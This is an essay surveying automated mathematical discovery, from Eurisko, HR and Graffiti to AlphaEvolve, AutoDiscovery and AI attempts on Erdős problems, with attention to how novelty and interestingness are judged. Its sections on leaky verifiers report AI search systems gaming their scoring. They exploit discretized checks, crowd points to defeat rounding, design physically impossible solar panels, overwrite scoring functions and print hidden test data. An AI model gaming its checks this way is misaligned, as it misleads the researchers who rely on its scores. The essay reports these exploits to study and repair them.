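One of the 11 heuristics advised looking for a fast way to compute a function's inverse before using it. Eurisko derived this from its experience with multiplication, which is quick, and factorization, which is slow. That is good advice for a programmer, but the project's goal was to find powerful heuristics for set theory or number theory, and none of the 11 was one. Lenat suggested that simple induction and analogy could find little more in elementary mathematics because so many great minds had already explored it.

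The figure of 200 is hard to interpret. If Eurisko rated exactly 200 concepts as interesting, people agreed with it every time, which would be surprising for a program that gave H59 nearly full marks. If 200 remained after people rejected some of the program's choices, the number of rejections is missing, and that number would show how reliable the ratings were.

Eurisko had a kind of novelty check. Lenat noticed that its "new" concepts were frequently equivalent to old ones, so he had the program compare the slots that defined them. It could recognize the same conditions listed in a different order, and it could run two procedures on the same inputs to see whether the results matched. This was a reasonable way to test whether a concept was new to the system, but it did not compare concepts with published mathematics.

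### AlphaEvolve and leaky verifiers

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works somewhat like Eurisko's fleet design. A language model rewrites programs, a scoring program (also called a verifier) runs them and rates their output, and high-scoring programs become the basis for further changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

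Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve kept finding loopholes in the setup of a problem. This happened, for example, when the verifier checked a condition only at separate points, although the condition should hold everywhere.

Their clearest case concerns triangles in large networks, meaning triples of points that are all joined to each other. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles when a given share of all pairs are joined. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the exact answer, which forms a curve. AlphaEvolve had to approximate this curve by proposing 100 networks. Each network gave one point on a chart of the share of triangles against the share of joined pairs. The verifier connected neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving better scores to smaller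 areas.

The flaw is that the true curve bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line between two of them passes below it. The minimum share of triangles in a network is 0 when half of all pairs are joined and 2/9 when two thirds are joined. Halfway between, at 7/12, the straight line gives 1/9, or about 0.111, but Razborov's formula shows that the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

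The team noticed because the area was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible. Without that curve, as on an open problem, they might have mistaken the same score for a new record.

They fixed the verifier by making it assume the worst case between points. Suppose a network has a share *t* of triangles when a share *p* of pairs is joined. The minimum for any smaller share of pairs is at most *t*, and for a larger share *q* it is at most *t* + 3(*q* − *p*). The verifier now used these limits instead of straight lines. In the example, the limits at 7/12 are 0.222 and 0.25, and the verifier takes the lower one. This overestimates the true value of 0.119, but adding more networks brings the estimate down toward the curve and can never push it below the curve. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct answer.

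Rounding caused a similar problem. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. The team used AlphaEvolve to search for a counterexample, and their first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. Tao (2025) recalls in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made the distances indistinguishable. The verifier that Georgiev and colleagues published divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the corners together makes the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

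Such loopholes are hard to foresee. One user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, said the system had created a new type of list and redefined its "length". The AlphaEvolve team had collected common patterns of such exploits and given them to a second agent, which reviewed each experiment before it began. That helped, but new exploits still commonly appeared during the search.

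### Floating solar panels

The same thing happens when the verifier is a physics simulation. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat panel. They scored each arrangement by its simulated energy yield over one June day in Boston.

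The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of the panels hung in midair. A coding agent examined the designs together with a human expert, identified the problem and proposed a fix. The new check started from the panels touching the ground, followed shared corners from panel to panel, and penalized any design with panels it had not reached.

The next search again produced high scores, this time from slivers less than a millimeter wide and from stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator traced light in discrete steps and missed surfaces separated by such tiny gaps, so several panels could collect the same light without shading each other. The researchers patched the flaws and searched again.

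For a fixed amount of panel, the best design that survived collected 2,330.5 milliwatt-hours in the simulation, 2.9% more than the 2,265.3 collected by the "open cube" that other researchers had published in 2012. The earlier fourfold figure isn't directly comparable because its baseline was a flat panel, but a reader who had seen only that figure would have expected a much larger improvement.

The floating panel is the less serious exploit, because someone could perhaps hold it up with thin supports and keep much of the benefit. The other exploit requires panels that absorb light and also let that same light through to the next panel, which nobody can build.

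### Verifiers inherited from earlier work

In the examples so far, researchers found flaws in verifiers they had set up themselves. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found flaws in verifiers that other teams had already used to compare discovery systems. They came across them while adapting the tests for AgentDiscover. Three examples are:

| Task | Shortcut | Score with shortcut | Best honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
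| Remove noise from a signal | Return only two samples | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |
| Reorder a table so that a language model can reuse text it has already processed | Discard the table and repeat one long row | 0.994 | 0.737 |
| Assign computing work before the next load arrives | Print the hidden test loads, then write the answers into later programs | 0.201 | 0.153 |

The verifier for the first task did not check the length of the output, and the verifier for the second did not check that the rows came from the original table. The third exploit was possible because the system showed the model, as feedback, anything a program printed, and because every test used the same loads in the same order.

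Some verifiers were even easier to fool because they ran the candidate program in the same process that computed the score. In the signal task, a program could replace the function that measured correlation with one that always returned a billion, which gave the program a score of about 200 million.

The researchers now run each program separately, accept only its proposed solution, check that solution against the original data, and compute the score in a process the program can't access. They also keep the hidden data where the program can't reach it and no longer pass on printed output. This is the same basic idea as Lenat's protected layer, but with much more attention to what passes in and out.

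A better score on the signal task still does not necessarily mean a more accurate signal. The scoring formula rewards smoothness, but the true signal oscillates, so the exact right answer would score only 0.727. After the correction, all five systems in the comparison scored higher than that, from 0.7286 to 0.7948. The researchers kept the formula so that others could compare their results with earlier work.

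An inflated score can also damage the rest of a search. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, point out that if the search keeps selecting a program with an inflated score as a parent, its descendants spread through the population. Their system has a separate agent read the code of each successful program and bars suspicious ones from becoming parents. This check depends on the agent's judgment, so it is weaker than a verifier without the flaw that allowed the inflated score.

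### Repairs, and why they do not measure novelty

The most dependable repairs make the score match the task exactly or make it conservative. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, rounding makes it impossible to tell whether a line passes through a point or just misses it. Georgiev and colleagues therefore restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts. This makes the arithmetic exact, but the search can't find arrangements that require other values.

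The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. Tao reports that the verifier counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the optimal sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem.

Proof checking can cover cases that scoring cannot test. AlphaEvolve searched for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces based on prime numbers. Scoring can test a construction for many primes but not all. In three dimensions, another AI system wrote a general proof and a third converted it into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard to convert, so mathematicians checked it by hand.

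Discarding every result above a score limit is a much cruder repair. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud-scheduling task in which some programs located the scoring functions while running and used them to test possible answers. The researchers discovered this by reading the programs. Programs that didn't exploit the scoring reached about 0.01, and those that did typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This limit removes most of the exploits, but it would also remove a real breakthrough that scored above it.

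None of these repairs adds a comparison with prior art. After the repair to the triangle problem, AlphaEvolve could get the best possible score only by rediscovering Razborov's curve.

A reliable score can support a claim of novelty if people also know the best earlier result, because a construction that beats every earlier one cannot be a copy of any of them. Tao makes a similar argument about the cases in which AlphaEvolve improved on the literature. But someone has to find the earlier result, because the verifier does not supply it, and the team once missed one.

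AlphaEvolve produced a four-dimensional Kakeya set that seemed to improve noticeably on the best known construction. The construction was valid, but the mathematicians later found essentially the same one in an existing paper by Bukh and Chao. The mathematicians' own work still gave a more precise estimate of the set's size. They had not given AlphaEvolve the paper, and Tao says it is still unclear whether the system used it through its training data, found the construction independently, or started from related ideas.

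Groups of agents now produce such results faster than people can check them against earlier work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) assigned agents to five areas of optimization theory and physical science without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs, some of which a computer had checked step by step. Gusev and Bernal Neira do not know how much of this work is new, and estimate that a full review would take them months.

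## How can a program tell interesting conjectures from trivial ones?

People who use AlphaEvolve give it a task, and the task determines the score. A program that generates its own conjectures has no task to set the score, so its builder has to specify in advance what makes a conjecture worth reading. Builders have tried many formulas since Lenat set AM's scores by hand. Several remove repetition well, but none reliably separates important statements from trivial ones.

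### HR's measures

Simon Colton and his colleagues in Edinburgh wrote the program HR in the late 1990s and named it after the number theorists Hardy and Ramanujan. HR stores each concept as a table of examples. The table for "divisor" contains the pair (6, 3) because 3 divides 6. HR uses ten rules to turn old tables into new ones, for example by combining two tables or by collecting whatever a table leaves out. When a new table has the same contents as an old one, HR conjectures that the two definitions are equivalent and sends the conjecture to a theorem prover. If the prover fails, another program looks for a counterexample.

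HR can often turn one concept into about 20 new ones, and it can combine any two concepts, so it needs a way to choose among them. It ranks concepts by a weighted sum of scores, and the user sets the weights. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) compares these scores with those in AM, Graffiti and two other programs, and finds six kinds: fit with the stored data, novelty, surprise, applicability, ease of understanding, and usefulness for a task the user has set.

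It isn't hard to think of cases that fool the scores. The last two columns of this table are illustrations, not output from HR.

| Measure | What raises the score | Trivial, but scores well | Important, but scores badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | A small table of examples | Even primes (only 2) | Divisibility (482 pairs for the numbers up to 100) |
| Simplicity | Few earlier concepts in the definition | Numbers equal to themselves | The Riemann zeta function |
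| Novelty | Sorting the stored objects into groups that few other concepts produce | Numbers sorted by how many 7s they contain | Numbers *n* above 1 that divide (*n* − 1)! + 1, which are exactly the primes |
| Applicability | Covering a large share of the stored objects | Numbers that divide themselves | Perfect numbers (only 6 and 28 up to 100) |
| Surprise | Two equivalent definitions with few ingredients in common | A number is a power of 2 exactly when 1 is its only odd divisor | Quadratic reciprocity, a deep theorem that relates two primes by the same property in both directions |

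Programs differ on whether having few examples makes a concept more or less interesting. AM and GT, Susan Epstein's graph theory program, treated concepts with few examples as dull, while HR's parsimony score favors concepts with small data tables. Colton and colleagues point out that one program might discard "even primes" for having a single example, while another might value the concept because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime. They also count 43 AM heuristics for assessing concepts, 33 of which only derive a concept's interest from something else, such as a related concept that the user has named.

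These measures are therefore better treated as search settings than as a theory of what makes a conjecture interesting. The survey does not claim to validate them against human psychology.

### A theorem about divisors

One of HR's theorems is that if the divisors of a whole number add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. For example, 25 has three divisors, 1, 5 and 25, which add up to the prime 31.

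The proof is short. Write *n* as a product of powers of different primes. The sum of its divisors is then a product with one factor, 1 + *p* + … + *p*^*k*, for each prime power *p*^*k*. Every such factor is greater than 1, so if the sum is prime there can be only one of them, and *n* is a single prime power *p*^*k*. Its divisors are 1, *p*, …, *p*^*k*, which makes *k* + 1 of them. Suppose *k* + 1 = *ab*, with *a* and *b* both greater than 1. Then

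1 + *p* + … + *p*^(*ab* − 1) = (1 + *p* + … + *p*^(*a* − 1)) × (1 + *p*^*a* + *p*^(2*a*) + … + *p*^((*b* − 1)*a*))

and the sum is a product of two numbers greater than 1, so it isn't prime. Hence *k* + 1 must be prime.

The conjecture that a number whose divisors have a prime sum also has a prime number of divisors looks surprising at first, because there is no obvious link between a sum being prime and how many terms it has. HR measures the surprise of an equivalence by taking all the earlier concepts used to build its two definitions and finding the share that appear in only one. The same idea can be applied to this implication. If "sum of divisors is prime" uses divisors, sums and primes, and "number of divisors is prime" uses divisors, counting and primes, then two of the four concepts appear in only one definition, and the score is 0.5.

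The theorem is much less surprising once you see the proof. Only six numbers up to 100 meet the condition (2, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 64), and all are prime powers. When *p* is 2, the theorem reduces to the fact that 2^*m* − 1 can be prime only if *m* is prime, which mathematicians have known for centuries and prove in the same way. HR's result extends this to other primes. It would make a good exercise for students, but few other results seem likely to depend on it.

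HR's best-known concept is the refactorable number, a number divisible by the count of its divisors. For example, 8 has four divisors and is divisible by 4. The *Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, a reference database, did not contain these numbers, and Colton thought they were new. But Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had published a paper on them in 1990 under the name "tau numbers". According to Colton and colleagues, the refactorable numbers were one of 14 interesting sequences HR had found that were missing from the encyclopedia. They believed the other 13 were new, but absence from the encyclopedia is weak evidence of novelty.

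Colton wrote in a popular article that HR was possibly the first to find that all odd refactorable numbers are squares. A refactorable number is divisible by the number of its divisors, so an odd one must have an odd number of divisors, and only squares do. The result is trivial once one knows this fact about squares, and Colton conceded that it was "not exactly rocket science".

HR had by then added 20 concepts to the encyclopedia's 60,000. The editors accept only sequences they find interesting, so acceptance is a kind of human rating. But the rating is lenient, and it doesn't cover the concepts Colton's group chose not to submit.

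### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, is narrower. It proposes inequalities between invariants, which are numbers computed from a graph. Its 18th published conjecture, for example, is that a graph's chromatic number plus its radius is at most its largest degree plus the number of points with that degree. A point's degree is the number of lines that meet there. Some invariants take a very long time to compute, so a bound on one can be useful in practice.

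Most true inequalities are too weak to be worth anything. Larson, in *A Survey of Research in Automated Mathematical Conjecture-Making*, identifies Graffiti's central idea as the "Principle of the Strongest Conjecture": make the strongest conjecture that no known example refutes. Fajtlowicz put this into practice with the Dalmatian rule. Suppose the program has stored upper bounds *r*₁, *r*₂, … for an invariant *p*. It accepts a new bound *q* if

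- *p*(*G*) ≤ *q*(*G*) for every graph *G* in the database, and
- *q*(*G*) is less than all of *r*₁(*G*), *r*₂(*G*), … for at least one graph *G* in the database.

The independence number α of a graph is the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. The number of points is *n*, the smallest degree is δ and the largest is Δ. The matching number ν is the largest number of lines, no two of which share an endpoint. The database has four graphs.

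| Graph | α | *n* − δ | *n* − ν | *n* − 1 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5-cycle | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4-vertex path | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4-leaf star | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the program starts with *n* − δ. It then accepts *n* − ν, which is lower on the path. If it had started with *n* − ν, it would have accepted *n* − δ, which is lower on the triangle. It keeps both in either order, then rejects *n* − 1, which is true of every graph that has an edge but is never lower than both of the others.

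Whether the rule accepts *n* − 1 depends on its wording, because *n* − 1 ties with the stored bounds on the star. Colton and colleagues print the condition as "less than or equal to", which the tie would satisfy. The code of TxGraffiti, a later program in the same tradition, requires the new bound to be strictly smaller.

The example also shows the limits of the rule, which removed a redundant statement but kept two trivial bounds. Any point in an independent set has at least δ neighbors, all outside the set, so α ≤ *n* − δ. Each line of a matching has at least one end outside the set, so α ≤ *n* − ν.

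The program's choices also depend heavily on the database. Without the path, *n* − ν would never be lower than *n* − δ, so the program would reject *n* − ν. More seriously, the program would accept the false bound in the last column, α ≤ Δ, because it holds for all four graphs and is the lowest on the 5-cycle. The bound fails for a path with five points, which has an independence number of 3 and a largest degree of 2. Adding that path to the database would eliminate the conjecture, and Graffiti expands its database by storing such counterexamples.

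Graffiti has two other filters. The beagle rule discards inequalities whose two sides are too similar in meaning, such as *i* ≤ *i* + 1. The echo rule discards a conjecture about a special class of graphs if it also holds for a wider class. Larson and Van Cleemput reimplemented the Dalmatian rule and note that it works for any objects, mathematical or not, that have numerical properties.

### What mathematicians made of the conjectures

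By 2000, mathematicians had written more than 60 papers about Graffiti's conjectures. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) names Paul Erdős, Ronald Graham and Odile Favaron among those who took an interest. Erdős, Michael Saks and Vera Sós proved one of the conjectures, that a graph's radius is at most its independence number. *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021) recounts that another conjecture led Favaron, Mahéo and Saclé to prove that the independence number is at least the residue, a number computed from the graph's vertex degrees alone.

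This is much better evidence than exists for AM or HR, because the judges were outsiders who spent months of their own time. But Fajtlowicz had already filtered the conjectures they saw. He left out any he could easily prove, removed older ones by hand when a stronger one came along, and sent promising ones to people who might like them. The 60 papers therefore reflect both the program's output and his choices.

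Larson finds that a conjecture-making program's success correlates strongly with whether its designer aimed it at statements relevant to mathematicians' questions. That seems right to me of Graffiti, whose bounds were useful before anyone asked whether they were interesting.

People are still settling conjectures from Graffiti.pc, Ermelinda DeLaViña's successor to Graffiti. Ferudun's *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proves numbers 141, 142 and 143. *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* (2026) shows that number 194 is false, so a conjecture can evidently be good enough to attract attention for years and still be wrong.

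### Fitting the bound to the data

TxGraffiti, by Randy Davila, computes the best coefficients for a bound instead of trying out ready-made expressions. To bound α by a multiple of another invariant *g* plus a constant, it looks for the numbers *m* and *b* that

minimize the sum of *m*·*g*(*G*) + *b* − α(*G*) over all the graphs, subject to α(*G*) ≤ *m*·*g*(*G*) + *b* for each of them.

This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. With few graphs, the resulting bound fits the data too closely. For example, if *g* is the number of points, the four graphs above give α ≤ 1.5*n* − 3.5, which is false for a star with three leaves.

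*The Optimist* (2024) describes how TxGraffiti ranks its results by touch number, the number of graphs on which the two sides are equal. A bound with a high touch number is exact on many graphs, so nobody can improve it on those graphs. In the table, *n* − δ and *n* − ν each have a touch number of 2, and *n* − 1 has 1. The false bound, Δ, ranks first with 3.

*In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) presents four TxGraffiti conjectures that had withstood tests on hundreds of graphs and extensive efforts at proof. Being hard to prove can make a conjecture more interesting. Colton and colleagues remark that Fermat's last theorem could easily have ended up in the appendix of a number theory text if it had been easier to prove. But a program can't score a new conjecture on difficulty, because nobody has tried to prove it yet.

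Pastorek (2026) tested these filters on a much larger scale in *AutoGraphForge*. The system uses a relative of TxGraffiti to generate conjectures from a few thousand graphs, then searches 348,207 graphs for counterexamples. In a trial run, 1,249 of 3,959 candidates, nearly a third, were false.

Unlike the Dalmatian rule, AutoGraphForge also compares candidates with 559 known relations. It uses a linear program to check whether a weighted average of known bounds already implies the candidate. For example, let κ be the minimum number of vertices, and λ the minimum number of edges, that one must remove to disconnect a graph, and let δ be the graph's minimum degree. A classical theorem states that κ ≤ λ ≤ δ. The candidate κ ≤ ½δ + ½λ therefore adds nothing, because it is the average of the known bounds κ ≤ δ and κ ≤ λ.

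After several rounds, 6,522 conjectures remained. Pastorek examined the 100 with the highest touch numbers and found many of them trivial. One was that a graph whose radius is below some limit must be connected, but radius is defined only for connected graphs. An automatic audit then flagged 52 of the 100: 49 as known results, two as consequences of other remaining conjectures, and one as having an unnecessary condition. Pastorek did not know the other 48 to be trivial or false. The main run had flagged only 33 known results among all the remaining conjectures, so the two counts presumably come from different versions of the check.

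### Compression

A more general idea is that a statement matters if it makes other things shorter. For proofs, one can write this as

gain(*S*) = [*L*(*P*₁) + … + *L*(*P*ₘ)] − [*L*(*P*₁ | *S*) + … + *L*(*P*ₘ | *S*)] − *L*(*S*)

Here *L*(*P*ᵢ) is the length of the shortest known proof of theorem *i*, and *L*(*P*ᵢ | *S*) is its length when the proof can cite *S*. The last term is the length of the statement and proof of *S*. Suppose ten proofs repeat the same 40-line argument. A lemma that takes 42 lines to state and prove replaces each repetition with a one-line citation, so the gain is 10 × 39 − 42 = 348 lines. If only one proof used the argument, the gain would be 39 − 42 = −3 lines.

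The same idea applies to data. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and a tetrahedron has 4, 6 and 4. Euler's formula, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, holds for every polyhedron that is topologically a sphere, so a table of these counts can omit one of its three columns, which can be calculated from the other two. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes concepts such as groups and manifolds as abstractions that often compress data by unifying things that had seemed unrelated.

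Some trivial facts compress data just as well as interesting ones. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line in a graph. A set is a vertex cover exactly when the points outside it form an independent set, so if a graph has *n* points and its largest independent set has α, its smallest vertex cover has *n* − α. This follows almost directly from the definitions, yet it removes a column from a table of graphs, as Euler's formula does from a table of polyhedra. In a library of formal proofs, *a* + 0 = *a* may save more lines than any famous theorem, but few mathematicians would call it interesting.

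New results tend to score badly because no later proof cites them yet. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, did not shorten any other proofs when he wrote it down. A program that writes its own library could also exploit the score by adding a hundred near-copies of one theorem and then a lemma that shortens all their proofs.

These problems may explain why compression has had little practical use. Aggarwal and colleagues write that information-theoretic definitions of interestingness, which include compression, are still theoretical or rudimentary.

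### Letting the program find the measure

Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that makes conjectures from data about polyhedra, tries to prove them, and uses the outcome to decide what to conjecture next. They tested whether it could arrive at homology, an algebraic way of counting holes, from the data and linear algebra. Euler's formula fails for a shape like a picture frame, and homology supplies the missing term. The system succeeded, and the researchers removed parts of it in turn to measure what each contributed.

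They chose this problem partly because the right answer is known, so they did not have to judge whether an unfamiliar concept was interesting. The input probably helped a good deal. Each surface came as a pair of matrices recording which edges bound which triangles and which points bound which edges. The modern definition of homology uses exactly these matrices, and Euler had nothing like them. AM presents the same difficulty, since part of its success came from a good representation in LISP.

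In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) let a program write the function that scores interestingness. Their environment, Fermat, has a fixed set of actions for defining concepts, stating conjectures and proving them. According to *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?*, one action turns multiplication into divisibility and another turns it into powers. Hundreds of actions are available at each step, and most lead to trivial statements or to existing concepts under new names.

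A language model proposes interestingness functions, and an evolutionary search keeps and modifies the better ones. The method can also extract useful pieces of code for later functions to reuse. Tsoukalas and colleagues report notable improvements in discovering elementary mathematics. A function that does well at this rediscovery task can identify the kind of concept already found in textbooks. That ability might carry over to new areas, but success on this task doesn't show that it will.

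### Bayesian surprise

In the sciences, a program can instead measure Bayesian surprise, the distance between its belief in a hypothesis before the evidence and its belief after it. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system guided by this measure. The user supplies a dataset but no question. Language models propose a hypothesis, write code to test it on the data and interpret the output.

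To measure belief, the system asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. With GPT-4o, *n* was 30. If the model answers "true" *k*₀ times before and *k*₁ times after, the two beliefs are beta distributions, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability:

before: Beta(1 + *k*₀, 1 + *n* − *k*₀)

after: Beta(1 + *k*₀ + *k*₁, 1 + 2*n* − *k*₀ − *k*₁)

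surprise = ∫ after(θ) · ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

The result counts only if the average belief reaches or crosses 0.5. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before seeing the result and 3 times after. The average falls from 25/32 (0.78) to 28/62 (0.45), so the result counts, with a surprise score of about 7.6. With 7 "true" answers after the result, the average would be 32/62 (0.52) and the score would be zero.

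The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on earlier results. It divides its effort between branches that have produced many surprises and branches it has rarely visited. Agarwal and colleagues allowed it 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, in fields such as biology and economics. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods that used the same score, which is evidence for the search method but not for the score.

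To test the score, they ran the same search with four different scores and had people with advanced degrees in science or technical fields rate 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses. Three people rated each hypothesis.

| Score that guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked directly about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
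| Model asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was far better than the alternatives at finding hypotheses that surprised people, but it made no visible difference to how interesting or useful people found the hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Alternatively, the raters may have given about three quarters to anything that sounded scientific. Including some deliberately dull hypotheses would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

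The paper calls the raters behind the 67% figure domain experts, but they were recruited based on a degree in a broad technical area, place of residence and fluent English, and some had little familiarity with the datasets. The figure is also higher than the results for raters with low, medium and high familiarity, which were 64%, 66% and 62%. An average of those three results can't be higher than all of them, so the 67% must come from a different calculation.

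Trivial findings can still score well on surprise. The team also wrote a program that ran simple, prewritten statistical tests on up to a million subsets of a dataset in under ten minutes. After a language model removed duplicates, an average of 109 surprises remained, which the team describes as shallow. Surprise also depends on what the model knows, so a fact every specialist knows can score highly. Most of the surprises AutoDiscovery found were hypotheses that the model had believed but the data failed to support. A generator that keeps making plausible but wrong guesses will produce many of these.

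In February 2026 the team revised the method. Yes-or-no answers had exaggerated the model's confidence, so it can now choose among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or decline to comment. The reward now depends on how far the average belief moves, so results near the 0.5 line can earn some reward.

Both versions of the rule give low scores to results that confirm what people already expect. Most mathematicians believed Fermat's last theorem long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. An observer who shared that belief would have given the proof a score of zero under the original rule and a small score under the new one.

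## How often are machine results in mathematics already known?

A conjecture can do well on all of these measures and still be decades old. The best record of how often this happens comes from Paul Erdős's problems, because AI systems have attempted hundreds of them and mathematicians have then looked for earlier solutions. In the most thorough study, from January 2026, nine of the 13 useful answers were already known. Later that year, AI systems began to settle famous problems, for which an overlooked solution is much less likely.

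### What "open" means on Bloom's list

Erdős scattered his questions over more than 1,000 papers, and the answers are at least as scattered. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom started erdosproblems.com in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, quote a rule of thumb that his label "open" means at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and found none.

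One failed search is weak evidence that a result is new. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", and some of the solutions were years old. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, as a passing example, decades before Erdős posed the question.

### GPT-5's ten solutions

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Instead of searching Google for a solution, as he once would have, he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

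According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder notes that his post sounded as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references. The post is no longer up.

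OpenAI's own November report, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, rightly put the ten solutions in a chapter called "Deep literature search", separate from its chapter on new results. Finding the solutions was still useful because keyword searches had missed these papers. According to Scientific American, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" by February 2026, mostly through literature search.

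### Seven hundred problems

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test that December. Feng and colleagues gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia's verifier checked arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose, and people then graded the responses it passed.

| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
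| Responses the verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Responses that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Of these, answers with Aletheia's own argument | 8 |
| Of these, answers with no known earlier solution | 4 |

Of the 200 graded responses, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. The team did not grade the 488 responses that the verifier had rejected, so the study does not show how many of those were correct.

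Graders sometimes disagreed even about whether an answer was correct. Of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, four accepted it and one objected that a crucial step only appealed to "standard comparison theorems". They debated the point without agreeing, and the team published the answer from another run instead.

Of the 13 meaningful answers, five relied on a published solution that Aletheia had found, although Bloom's page already had part of the solution to one of these, problem 1105. Aletheia produced the other eight arguments itself, and four of those turned out to have earlier solutions. A rate based on eight cases is rough, but it is probably the most direct estimate available of how often a machine's own proof of an obscure result repeats somebody else's. Finding more old solutions could only raise it.

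### Correct answers to the wrong question

The other 50 technically correct answers addressed questions that Erdős had not meant to ask, usually because of terminology. Some mathematical terms have several accepted meanings, and Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's site.

A model that confuses completeness with strong completeness can give a correct proof that doesn't answer the question asked. On one common definition, a set of whole numbers is complete if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different members, and strongly complete if this remains true after removing any finite number of members. The powers of 2 are complete because every whole number has a binary expansion, but they are not strongly complete, because without 1 all the sums are even.

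Sometimes the problem itself lacked a condition. Problem 728 concerns how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. Without a limit on *a* and *b*, one can set *n* = 1 and *b* = *a* + 1. The quotient is then (2*a*)! / (*a*!·(*a* + 1)!), which is always a whole number (for *a* = 3, it is 720/144 = 5). The gap is 2*a*, so it can be arbitrarily large while *n* stays at 1. Requiring *a* and *b* to be at most (1 − ε)*n*, for some fixed ε > 0, rules this out.

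Problem 75 was harder to diagnose. Aletheia solved a non-trivial question about infinite graphs that Bloom's site had copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated his own problem there. For a stronger version of the problem, the missing condition was a limit on the number of points in the graph. Aletheia solved this version too. Its argument needed one repair and was already essentially in a 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi, which Aletheia did not cite.

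### From nine new results to four

The team at one stage believed that nine of the solutions were new. That number fell to five by the time the paper came out in January, and to four in the February 5 version, as the mathematicians searched the literature and showed the solutions to outside experts. Every reduction came from sorting out the literature, not from a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues describe searching the literature and establishing what each problem meant as the longest and hardest part of the project.

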